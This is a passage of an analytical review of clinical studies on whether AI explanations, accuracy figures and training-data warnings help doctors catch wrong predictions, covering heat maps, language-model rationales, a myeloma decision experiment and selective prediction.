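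In a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute survey of more than 200 US oncologists, the vast majority said that oncologists should be able to explain to patients how AI works (Imaging Technology News, 2024). An oncologist could hold this view of a doctor's duty and still choose a more accurate black box for their own patients. The question also did not specify what the explanation should contain. Many of these oncologists might be satisfied with a general account of what the software does and how well it works, which would not require reasons for individual outputs.

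British doctors have raised a wider range of concerns. Hendrix cites a survey in which senior specialists worried mainly about liability, accuracy, understandability and the quality of the evidence. In separate interviews, primary care doctors feared that AI would disrupt their relationship with patients or miss unusual cases, but hoped that it would sort out the simple ones and deliver results faster. Neither study can rank these concerns as a choice experiment would, but they show what an experiment might have left out, such as who is liable when the software is wrong.

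Interviews often determine which features the experiments include, sometimes with very few people. Hendrix settled on six features after interviewing four primary care providers. von Wedel and Hagist consulted five radiologists and started with seven features, none of which was an explanation. They dropped automatic suggestions of alternative diagnoses, partly because the radiologists doubted that these could work and avoided tools that claimed to offer them. This was a sensible way to keep the survey simple, but the final ranking covers only features that five radiologists found important and believable.

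### Wanting accuracy and wanting to know it

Even a perfect choice experiment of this kind would not settle what to tell clinicians, because it compares a more accurate system with a better-explained one. Participants already know the sensitivity of every product in the survey, so choosing one with 94% sensitivity gets them a better product but not the additional information that an explanation would provide. A hospital that has already bought its software must instead decide whether to show clinicians an accuracy figure, an explanation, a warning or some combination.

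This difference could make explanations look less valuable than they are. The survey assumes that "94% sensitivity" holds for every hospital and every kind of patient. In practice, a clinician has to wonder whether a figure from elsewhere still applies, and may want an explanation partly for that reason. If the Australian professionals had been unsure whether a system's outlines were as precise as the developer claimed, they might have offered more than 59 minutes for some insight into its reasoning.

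The survey wording could also make explanations look more valuable than they are. Hendrix's best level of transparency was a rationale that clinicians could understand, and participants had no reason to suspect it might be wrong. Real post hoc explanations can be easy to understand but misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Participants told that one explanation in five was misleading might have given up much less sensitivity in exchange for explanations.

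Studies have tested warnings about limitations even less. Hendrix's feature for diverse training data comes closest, but participants were again choosing a better product, one whose data represented more patients. Hendrix didn't ask them whether they would want to know about a gap in the data that nobody could fix. A direct test would keep the AI system the same and vary only what the clinician could see. One version of the screen might show the system's accuracy in similar patients, another the reasons for its output, and a third the groups of patients in whom nobody had tested it.

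For now, interviews are the best evidence of how clinicians choose between reliability and explanation. The groups of pathologists, intensive care staff and Dutch clinicians described earlier were small, and the interviewers didn't make them choose one kind of information over another. But many of their questions were about how well a system's past performance applies to the patient in front of them, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy figure or a list of influential factors.

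## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions

Clinicians in the choice experiments gave up accuracy or time for explanations because they assumed the explanations would be useful. Supporters value explanations mainly as a way to catch wrong outputs. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians the same outputs with and without explanations. Explanations help if they lead clinicians to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones.

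A rise in total accuracy doesn't show that explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions. If an explanation leads clinicians to accept six more correct yes-or-no outputs and three more wrong ones, they make three more correct decisions overall but catch three fewer errors. A hospital might still want the explanation, but it couldn't count on its clinicians to stop the software's mistakes. Comparing explained AI with no AI is even less informative, because the difference includes the effect of the prediction itself.

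Few explanations have been shown to help clinicians catch wrong predictions. Marks on a scan have helped clinicians accept correct outputs they might otherwise have rejected. Written rationales have had mixed effects, and in one experiment they made wrong advice harder to resist.

### Marks on scans

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians diagnostic advice with or without a mark on the X-ray, and told them that it came from either an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice labeled as coming from an AI, and those who weren't radiologists gained considerably more than those who were. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the marks help physicians catch wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves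 interpretation among nonexperts* quotes the researchers' warning about "blind over-reliance" when the software is wrong.

A later trial, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), included wrong advice. In it, 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once unaided, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the scan. The marks reduced under-reliance (rejecting correct predictions) and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that did show a bleed. The gain was on correct predictions, so it isn't evidence that clinicians caught more of the wrong ones.

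Reducing the rejection of correct AI outputs was still the more valuable gain in this trial. The AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans, so a clinician who rejected 15% of its correct outputs made six errors. Over-reliance would cause as many errors only if the clinician followed six of the ten wrong outputs. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), which describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also reports that rejecting AI advice was more common and more harmful than over-relying on it. AI advice raised the professionals' accuracy by only two percentage points.

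*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the brain scan trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. If clinicians alone were right on 80% of scans, for example, their accuracy would rise to 88%. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure combines the effects of the prediction and the marks.

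Experiments that add the explanation as a separate step suggest that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. They were right on 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. Across the 875 readings, the prediction produced a net gain of about 45 correct answers. The heat map added about seven more, which could easily be chance. The heat map could also have led the surgeons to accept more right predictions but catch fewer wrong ones, leaving the total almost unchanged.

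Explanations can also affect clinicians differently, which averages can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations made them more confident but didn't change how much they trusted or relied on the model, and some did worse with the explanations than without.

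Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch biased predictions in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, and deliberately biased some of the models, for instance to predict heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Heat maps should be most useful in such cases, because they can show that a prediction relies on something irrelevant. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 when shown with heat maps. That difference could be due to chance, so the heat maps did little or nothing to protect clinicians from the bias.

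### Written rationales for radiologists

Recent experiments have tested whether explanations that language models write in ordinary medical prose work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

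Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, and 7.2 points higher than that of the group with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures for how often radiologists followed the model suggest otherwise:

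| GPT-4's output | Plain answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis just as often with a step-by-step rationale as with a plain answer, so the rationale didn't help them catch errors. They did accept more correct diagnoses with the rationale, mainly those for which the explanation was faulty. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have been more hesitant about those cases, so they were probably judging the diagnosis by what they already knew.

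Part of the 7.2-point lead arose because GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). If radiologists are right on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, that 5-point difference raises their accuracy by 3.5 points, about half the lead. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for the rationale. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this also removes the cases where the support made the most difference.

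The comparison has two other weaknesses. The plain answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief justification, so the study partly compared short explanations with long ones. The formats also produced errors on different cases, and GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases when it reasoned step by step, so a different four might have given a different rate.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse, although doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, followed the list's top suggestion in 80% of the cases where both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, and that the radiologists then stopped thinking about diagnoses that weren't on it.

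### Physicians and laypeople looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran separate experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 laypeople. The study came out in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Participants looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms. The basic form gave only the prediction and the model's confidence. The other three added a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

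The physicians had to name the condition in each image, and the AI was right on about 79% of the images. Without AI help, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time. The basic prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written rationale by 17.7. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that the rationale helped more than the basic prediction. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four forms of assistance. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from one of the universities involved, says that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians.

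The accuracy figures cannot fully show how often physicians followed wrong advice. Physicians who were right on 11.5% of images could lose at most 11.5 percentage points. A physician who switched from one wrong condition to the AI's different wrong condition had also followed bad advice, but their accuracy stayed at zero.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images where the AI was right. They found fewer among physicians than among 320 medical students who did the same task. This measure has a similar weakness, because it can count people as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of naming each condition. On two images where the AI is wrong, the physician will miss both 78% of the time and count as deferential. Part of the gap between physicians and students may therefore reflect how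 much they knew about skin rather than how critically they used the AI.

Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw written rationales (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Physicians who recognize when they might be wrong can ask a dermatologist, which the experiment didn't allow. The rationales could therefore be more useful in a clinic than their effect on accuracy suggests.

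Half of the participants saw the AI's output before giving any answer. This increased the share of physicians who were deferential, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, with written rationales. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong.

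The laypeople had an easier task, which was to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of every 12 images. Their results show most clearly how an explanation can raise average accuracy and over-reliance together:

| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
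| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Every form of explanation made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, and the written rationale had the largest effect in both directions. The rationale helped overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it raised performance by 4.8 points on images where the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points where the AI was wrong. At those rates, laypeople would do better without the rationale if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

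These numbers are weak evidence about physicians, who had a different task and much more knowledge. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's own department, Columbia DBMI, says the effect fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

### More confidence, the same accuracy

Explanations often change how clinicians feel about a decision more than the decision itself. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The system plots a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the factors that most influenced the prediction, compares the patient with others, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. With AICare, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses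 were about as accurate as without it.

With 16 participants, Zhu and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They also tested all of AICare's features together, so nobody can tell which one raised confidence. Greater confidence helps only when the decision is right. A nephrologist who is more confident in a wrong risk estimate is less likely to order the test that would correct it.

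Clinicians' ratings of a system are no better as a guide. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), physicians put 25 clinical dilemmas to three language models and rated the answers. They later rated answers without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Their satisfaction was not correlated with how accurate or relevant the cited literature was. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were clinically correct, so the physicians may have judged the advice well but been careless about the references, even though references are the part of such an answer that a reader can check.

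### Evidence to check, or a sign of competence

An explanation can affect a clinician in two ways. It can point to something the clinician can check, such as a spot on a scan or an item in the record. It can also make the software seem competent, because the software gives reasons. Only the first effect should depend on what the explanation contains. The second makes every output more believable, including the wrong ones.

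Suppose a clinician knows that a system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of right outputs but only 45% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds that the output is right from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, which raises the chance from 80% to 89%. An unconvincing explanation lowers the chance to 42%, which is a good reason to look again. But if the explanations look convincing 90% of the time whether the output is right or wrong, the chance stays at 80%, and a clinician who feels surer after reading one is mistaken.

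*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the effects of image and text explanations. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice. The advice came with no explanation, a heat map, a written rationale or both, for 20 X-rays each. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Averaged over all the X-rays, the four versions made no significant difference. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with a written rationale than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less often than with both together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written rationale, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions. They also liked the rationales best, and thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the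 version with rationales, although the underlying model was the same. This would be expected if they took the text as a sign of competence.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation could accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, so a largely accurate explanation could accompany wrong advice. Explanations helped when sound ones accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were right 6.3 percentage points more often than those who saw no explanation. Explanations tended to do harm when their quality didn't match that of the advice. If the advice was wrong but the explanation contained a lot of true information, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

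These effects were weaker for text than for heat maps. Someone who knows where pneumonia should appear can see that a heat map highlights the wrong part of the chest, but a written rationale for the wrong disease can read as well as one for the right disease. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the harmful version of this effect, in which persuasive explanations create unwarranted trust.

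This also helps explain why non-specialists gain most from marks on a scan. For an emergency doctor, finding a small bleed among dozens of images may be harder than recognizing it once it is pointed out. A mark shows the doctor where to look, whereas a radiologist would probably have looked there anyway. The same reasoning suggests that marks are less useful when the AI misses a bleed, because the bleed is then unmarked and the doctor must search the whole scan without help.

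A written explanation helps less when the prediction is about an image, because the reader needs expertise to check it. Xu and colleagues describe an unusual but harmless mole that the AI labeled a melanoma. The written rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. A dermatologist can judge whether the asymmetry is enough to matter, but a layperson told to look for asymmetry will probably see it. According to MIT IMES, laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, which is the opposite of what would happen if they were checking the explanations.

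Written reasons can work well when the evidence is also in words. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, laypeople answered logic questions from a law school admissions test with help from an AI that was right on six of ten. Participants who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw a rationale written by a language model accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. The rationales helped with both right and wrong answers because a reader can compare each step of the argument with the question. On visual puzzles, participants who saw written rationales corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate for any format, although the differences between formats could be due to chance. The two tasks used different models and none of the participants were clinicians, so the results are better evidence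 that written reasons help when readers can check them against text than evidence of what would happen in a hospital.

Some clinical reasoning can be checked, like the reasoning in the logic questions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* describes a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Adenosine is the standard first drug, but it can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma. An AI agent identified the asthma, searched for guidelines and recommended verapamil instead. A physician can check every part of that rationale against the patient's record and the public guideline.

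The three physicians in that study preferred the agent's reasoning to that of the version without tools in 84% of 315 cases, but still relied on many of its wrong answers. Visible searches and citations let readers check an answer, but also make it look well researched to someone who doesn't check. The physicians were ranking outputs for exam-style cases, so the study can't show how often they would have opened the guideline before treating a patient.

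### Replies from defenders of explanations

Defenders of explanations can argue, with some justification, that these experiments tested poor ones. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes research from October 2026 on four models that produce heat maps for chest X-rays. The highlighted areas did not always match those that radiologists considered relevant. The researchers think the models may diagnose first and then fit the heat map to the diagnosis, in which case the map couldn't reveal a faulty diagnosis. This would be an example of the earlier worry that post hoc explanations misrepresent how a model reached its output.

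It's unclear what would make a heat map better, though. Two radiologists gave a higher rating to a model whose maps overlapped less with the radiologists' own markings. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the tissue around an abnormality.

Better explanations also don't necessarily help people catch errors. In the skin experiment, written rationales were the form of explanation that helped physicians least, whether dermatologists had graded their quality high or low. In the X-ray experiment, true statements in support of a wrong diagnosis made matters worse. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks worse when the output is wrong, and a language model that writes equally well whether it is right or wrong removes that signal. Kayser and colleagues' combination of text and heat map is more promising, because readers can notice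 the contradiction when a confidently worded paragraph appears next to a heat map that highlights the wrong part of the lung.

This criticism is fairer when applied to the models. Spitzer and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. If a model makes fewer errors, an explanation that simply makes clinicians accept more of its outputs will do more good on average, as the laypeople's results suggest. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch, because clinicians will see them less often and the rationales may be more persuasive. We can't tell from experiments with older models which effect is larger.

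Another reply is that the users were untrained. Most participants first met the software in the experiment and used it for a few dozen cases at most. Over months, people might learn which explanations to distrust. The way clinicians use explanations may also depend on experience. Senior clinicians using AICare questioned the data behind its predictions more actively than junior ones, who used it mainly to organize their own analysis. But the seniors took slightly longer, and the group as a whole was no more accurate. Long experience of radiology didn't stop the list of five diagnoses from misleading Spitzer and colleagues' participants either. Training in the software itself might work better, although Cai and colleagues' materials for pathologists didn't reliably improve how they used an AI assistant. A fair test would train one group to look for signs of a bad explanation, then compare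 how many wrong outputs the trained and untrained groups rejected.

Defenders can also say that accuracy is not the only aim, since an explanation can be useful without helping anyone catch an error. Clinicians may need reasons to account for a decision, answer a patient's objection or know when to ask a colleague. The better match between confidence and accuracy among physicians in Xu and colleagues' study and the lighter workload with AICare are benefits of this kind.

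But that justification doesn't support using an explanation as a safeguard. If a hospital adopts error-prone software because it expects clinicians to see the software's reasons and overrule it when necessary, it is relying on an effect that most of these experiments failed to find. Explanations also take time. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 43 seconds on one with text and a heat map, a difference of about 12 minutes over 100 X-rays. A department might use that time better by having a second person read the most doubtful scans.

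## What physicians did when told a patient was unlike the training data

A warning that a patient is unlike the training data is quick to read and can reverse the right response to an output, as in the earlier threshold example. Few experiments have looked at what clinicians do after reading one. The most detailed is the study by Hussain and colleagues on multiple myeloma, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. Four of its cases included this warning, one of which was described earlier: the warning lowered physicians' confidence but changed few of their decisions.

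### How the myeloma experiment worked

Hussain and colleagues recruited 32 physicians from two academic institutions in early 2023. Each physician worked through 12 invented cases in random order. Every case described a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma, but they differed in how much help he needed at home, whether he had chronic kidney disease or a chronic lung disease, and whether his cancer had a high-risk genetic profile. The physicians chose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue," so they couldn't rely on experience with real drugs.

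They received the information in stages. After each stage they chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

1. They saw the results of a simulated randomized trial. Patients on red went longer without their cancer getting worse, and side effects were similar. A banner stated whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw a simulated machine-learning model's predictions for this patient, which might agree with the trial or contradict it. From here on, they also rated the model's reliability.
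3. They read whether the training data had included patients like this one, and how well the model had performed on patients from other institutions.
4. In three of the cases, they also read whether the model could reproduce the trial's results when researchers applied it to the records of similar patients outside the trial.

The performance figures in the third stage were excellent, including a concordance index of 0.91. This means that, given two patients, the model correctly picks the one whose cancer will worsen first about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

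### One case from start to finish

The man in case K needed a lot of help at home and had kidney disease and a high-risk cancer. Physicians saw a banner warning that he was too ill to have qualified for the trial, but 25 of the 32 still chose red, the better treatment in the trial. After seeing the model's prediction that red would give him no survival benefit, 23 of the 25 switched to blue, leaving 30 physicians on blue and two on red.

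The physicians then learned that the training data had included no similar patients. Their average confidence fell from 6.4 to 5.5, and their rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.6 to 4.8. Three of them changed treatment. The number choosing red rose only from two to three, so one of the three must have switched to blue, and only two of the 30 physicians who had chosen blue switched to red.

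The man in case G was the same as the man in K except that he had no kidney disease, so the training data included patients like him. Again, 25 physicians first chose red, and 18 of them switched to blue after seeing the model's predictions. Confidence then rose from 5.8 to 6.4 after the physicians read that the training data represented him well. In K, confidence fell even though the performance figures were similar, which suggests that physicians noticed the warning. But the warning made no visible difference to treatment. At the end, 27 physicians chose blue for the man in G, and 29 chose it for the man in K, whom the training data didn't represent at all.

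Staying with blue in case K wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the case had no right answer and the trial had also excluded patients like this one. A physician who stopped trusting the model had no good reason to trust the trial instead. The earlier switch is more worrying, because physicians made it before they knew anything about how the developers had trained or tested the model. Physicians also switched in case D, where the trial clearly applied because the patient qualified for it. All 32 first chose red, but 28 switched to blue when the model predicted no survival benefit and worse side effects with red.

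### Cases in which the warning changed more decisions

Three other cases carried the same warning. The table gives the number of physicians who chose red at each stage, with case G for comparison.

| Case | Similar patients in training data | Red after the trial results | Red after the predictions | Red after the training facts | Change in confidence after the training facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
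| G | Yes | 25 | 7 | 5 | 5.8 to 6.4 |
| I | No | 27 | 29 | 24 | 6.6 to 5.9 |
| J | No | 21 | 28 | 22 | 7.3 to 5.5 |
| K | No | 25 | 2 | 3 | 6.4 to 5.5 |
| L | No | 21 | 27 | 18 | 6.8 to 5.5 |

In case J, the model's predictions moved seven physicians to red and the warning moved six to blue, canceling almost all of the predictions' effect. In case L, nine physicians left red after the warning, more than the net gain from the predictions. Physicians changed treatment at this stage in 25 of 128 decisions (20%) across the four cases with a warning, compared with 15 of 256 (6%) across the eight cases with reassuring facts. The warning therefore seems to have changed some decisions, and case K alone understates its effect.

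It is unclear why K was different. The man in case L was the same apart from his lung disease, but the model predicted worse side effects with blue in his case. Physicians may have found it easier to disregard a prediction about side effects than one about survival, which most of them said they put first. In K, most of the group would also have had to change their minds a second time within a few minutes to go back to red. With 32 physicians, some of the difference could also be chance.

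Reassuring facts about the training data mostly affected physicians' confidence. In case B, the model also predicted better survival with red, but worse side effects. Physicians' confidence fell from 7.1 to 6.0 when they saw this prediction, then rose to 6.6 when they learned that the training data represented the patient well. Only one of them changed treatment after learning this. In case H, where 23 physicians had just switched to blue, the same reassurance raised confidence from 6.4 to 7.6. It could not show whether the switch was right, since even a well-trained model is wrong about some patients.

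### What the physicians made of the information

The replication check in the fourth stage had a similar effect. In case E, physicians who read that the check had failed lowered their confidence from 7.2 to 5.8, but the number choosing red fell only from 27 to 26. When Hussain and colleagues asked at the end of the study what the check did, 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure or gave a wrong answer.

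Doctors don't need to understand a laboratory test to use its result, but they usually know what a raised result means for the patient. These physicians had no such experience with replication checks, so they could tell that a failure was bad news, but probably not how bad. They rated the influence of the facts about the training data on their decisions or confidence at 6.6 out of 10, which is higher than their choices suggest.

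Six of the physicians agreed to work through case K again in an interview, thinking aloud. All six chose blue after seeing the model's predictions, and four switched back to red after the warning. Only two physicians had done that in the survey, so at least two of the four must have responded differently the second time. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed affected them. Having to give reasons may also have made the warning harder to ignore, but six volunteers are too few to be sure.

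The other two interviewees stayed with blue, and both pointed to the model's good performance. One treated the warning as a disclaimer and said it increased their confidence because the model was "being honest about it," but their confidence in the treatment fell from 9 to 8 and their reliability rating stayed at 9. The other raised the model's reliability rating from 5 to 7 after reading the warning. A third interviewee raised it from 7 to 8 but went back to red, so a rating could fall when someone stayed with blue and rise when someone went back to red.

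Showing a system's weaknesses can therefore make it seem more trustworthy. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. Their trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they could see how uncertain the AI was and 3.2 when they couldn't, and they spent 39 seconds on each review instead of 45. This would be a good result if they saved the time on correct outlines, but the display did harm if they also hurried past faulty ones.

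### Other explanations for the unchanged choices

For several reasons, the experiment can't establish that warnings lower confidence without changing what doctors do, even though case K fits that pattern.

The warning appeared next to the performance figures, and at least two physicians thought the figures outweighed it. This may have been reasonable, because the figures came from patients at several other institutions, some of whom could have had kidney disease, though the text didn't give a number. Physicians might have reacted more strongly to the warning if they had read it alone or with a note that the figures didn't cover kidney patients.

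The physicians had also committed to a treatment before they read the warning. People tend to defend a choice they have just made, so the same warning might have had more effect if it had come earlier. That possibility has led to proposals to disclose limitations before the prediction appears.

The physicians always read about the training data after seeing the predictions, so it is unclear how many changed their minds because of what they read. Some would have changed their minds on a second look anyway. The cases with reassuring facts are an imperfect guide to how many, because reassurance also affects people. After a few cases, the physicians also knew this information was coming and may have started to anticipate it, which could have affected their responses.

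The experiment also limited physicians to choosing red or blue. In a hospital, an oncologist who has lost confidence in a prediction can ask a colleague, order another test or bring the case to a meeting of specialists. If half the physicians would have done one of these things in case K, the warning would have worked well, but the experiment would still have recorded no change in their choices. The fall in confidence may be the only recorded sign of such a reaction.

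Only 11% of the physicians invited took part. Of the 32 who did, 29 were still in training and none was over 40. Trainees have less experience with which to judge a model's prediction. One interviewee said that people in medicine aren't trained to think about the specific problems of machine learning, which probably applies to many senior doctors too.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

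A better experiment would randomly assign physicians to eight groups that all see the same cases. The groups would differ in whether they saw a warning, whether they saw the performance figures, and whether they read this information before or after making their first choice. If physicians responded to the warning only when the figures were missing, then seeing the figures kept them from responding. If they responded only when the warning came before their first choice, then the problem was commitment to that choice.

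The physicians would also need a third option, such as asking a specialist before treating. The cases would need known outcomes, with the model wrong more often for patients covered by the warning, so that researchers could tell a sensible response from an excessive one. The groups would have to be much larger, with about 200 decisions in each to distinguish reliably between 10% and 20% of physicians changing treatment.

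*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 420 US primary care physicians. The physicians first judged whether a patient should receive an antidepressant or a referral for attention deficit disorder. They then read a short or long description of an AI tool, and finally saw its recommendation. Two-thirds of those who had decided against treatment changed their minds when the AI recommended it. The length of the description made no difference. However, a longer description is not the same as a warning, so this result doesn't show that disclosing a specific limitation would have no effect.

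Ryan and colleagues also asked the physicians whether they would have decided differently without the AI. Among those who had first decided against treatment and then saw a recommendation to treat, 27% said yes, although 67% had changed their decision. Clinicians' own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether an AI system, or a warning about it, has influenced them.

### Systems that warn by withholding a prediction

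A system can go further than a warning and withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Designers of such systems usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption with clinicians, in cases where the AI withheld some of its predictions about a patient and showed the rest. Withholding reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. According to a summary in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), clinicians who knew that the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model.

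The researchers suggest that some clinicians read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. If the screen shows a high risk of heart failure and "no prediction" for pneumonia, for example, a busy reader may think the AI found no pneumonia, when it made no assessment. Clinicians new to AI did worse when the system withheld predictions, but those with AI experience did not, so training might solve part of the problem. An explicit instruction might also help, such as "The AI can't assess pneumonia in this patient. Please check for it."

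*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested case-by-case warnings in a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of them contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light concerned the advice itself, whereas the warning in the myeloma experiment concerned the kind of patient. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figures.

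Such warnings also depend on the software detecting unfamiliar cases. Hussain and colleagues wrote their warnings in advance, but a working system has to measure how far a new patient or image lies from its training data. *PolypSAM-Open*, which outlines polyps during colonoscopy, does this and raises an alert when the distance is large. Its developers found that a standard version of the model rated surgical instruments as more typical of the training images than real polyps, so it could have outlined an instrument without any warning. Clinicians may take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is safe only if the alerts rarely miss an unfamiliar case.

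### Weaknesses that physicians had to discover themselves

Clinicians often get no warning about a system's limits and can learn about them only from the cases they treat. Two recent experiments give very different impressions of how well physicians learn this way.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as when several organ systems were abnormal. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible combinations of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. They varied the form of the AI's advice but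 did not test the effect of warning physicians about this weakness.

Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Some copied poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. Others often responded to poor advice by choosing a neighboring treatment, such as slightly more fluid, and these adjustments were frequently right. The myeloma experiment offered only a choice between red and blue, so it didn't allow such adjustments. Physicians without AI made the best choice in 47.1% of decisions, but the difference could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the advice helped.

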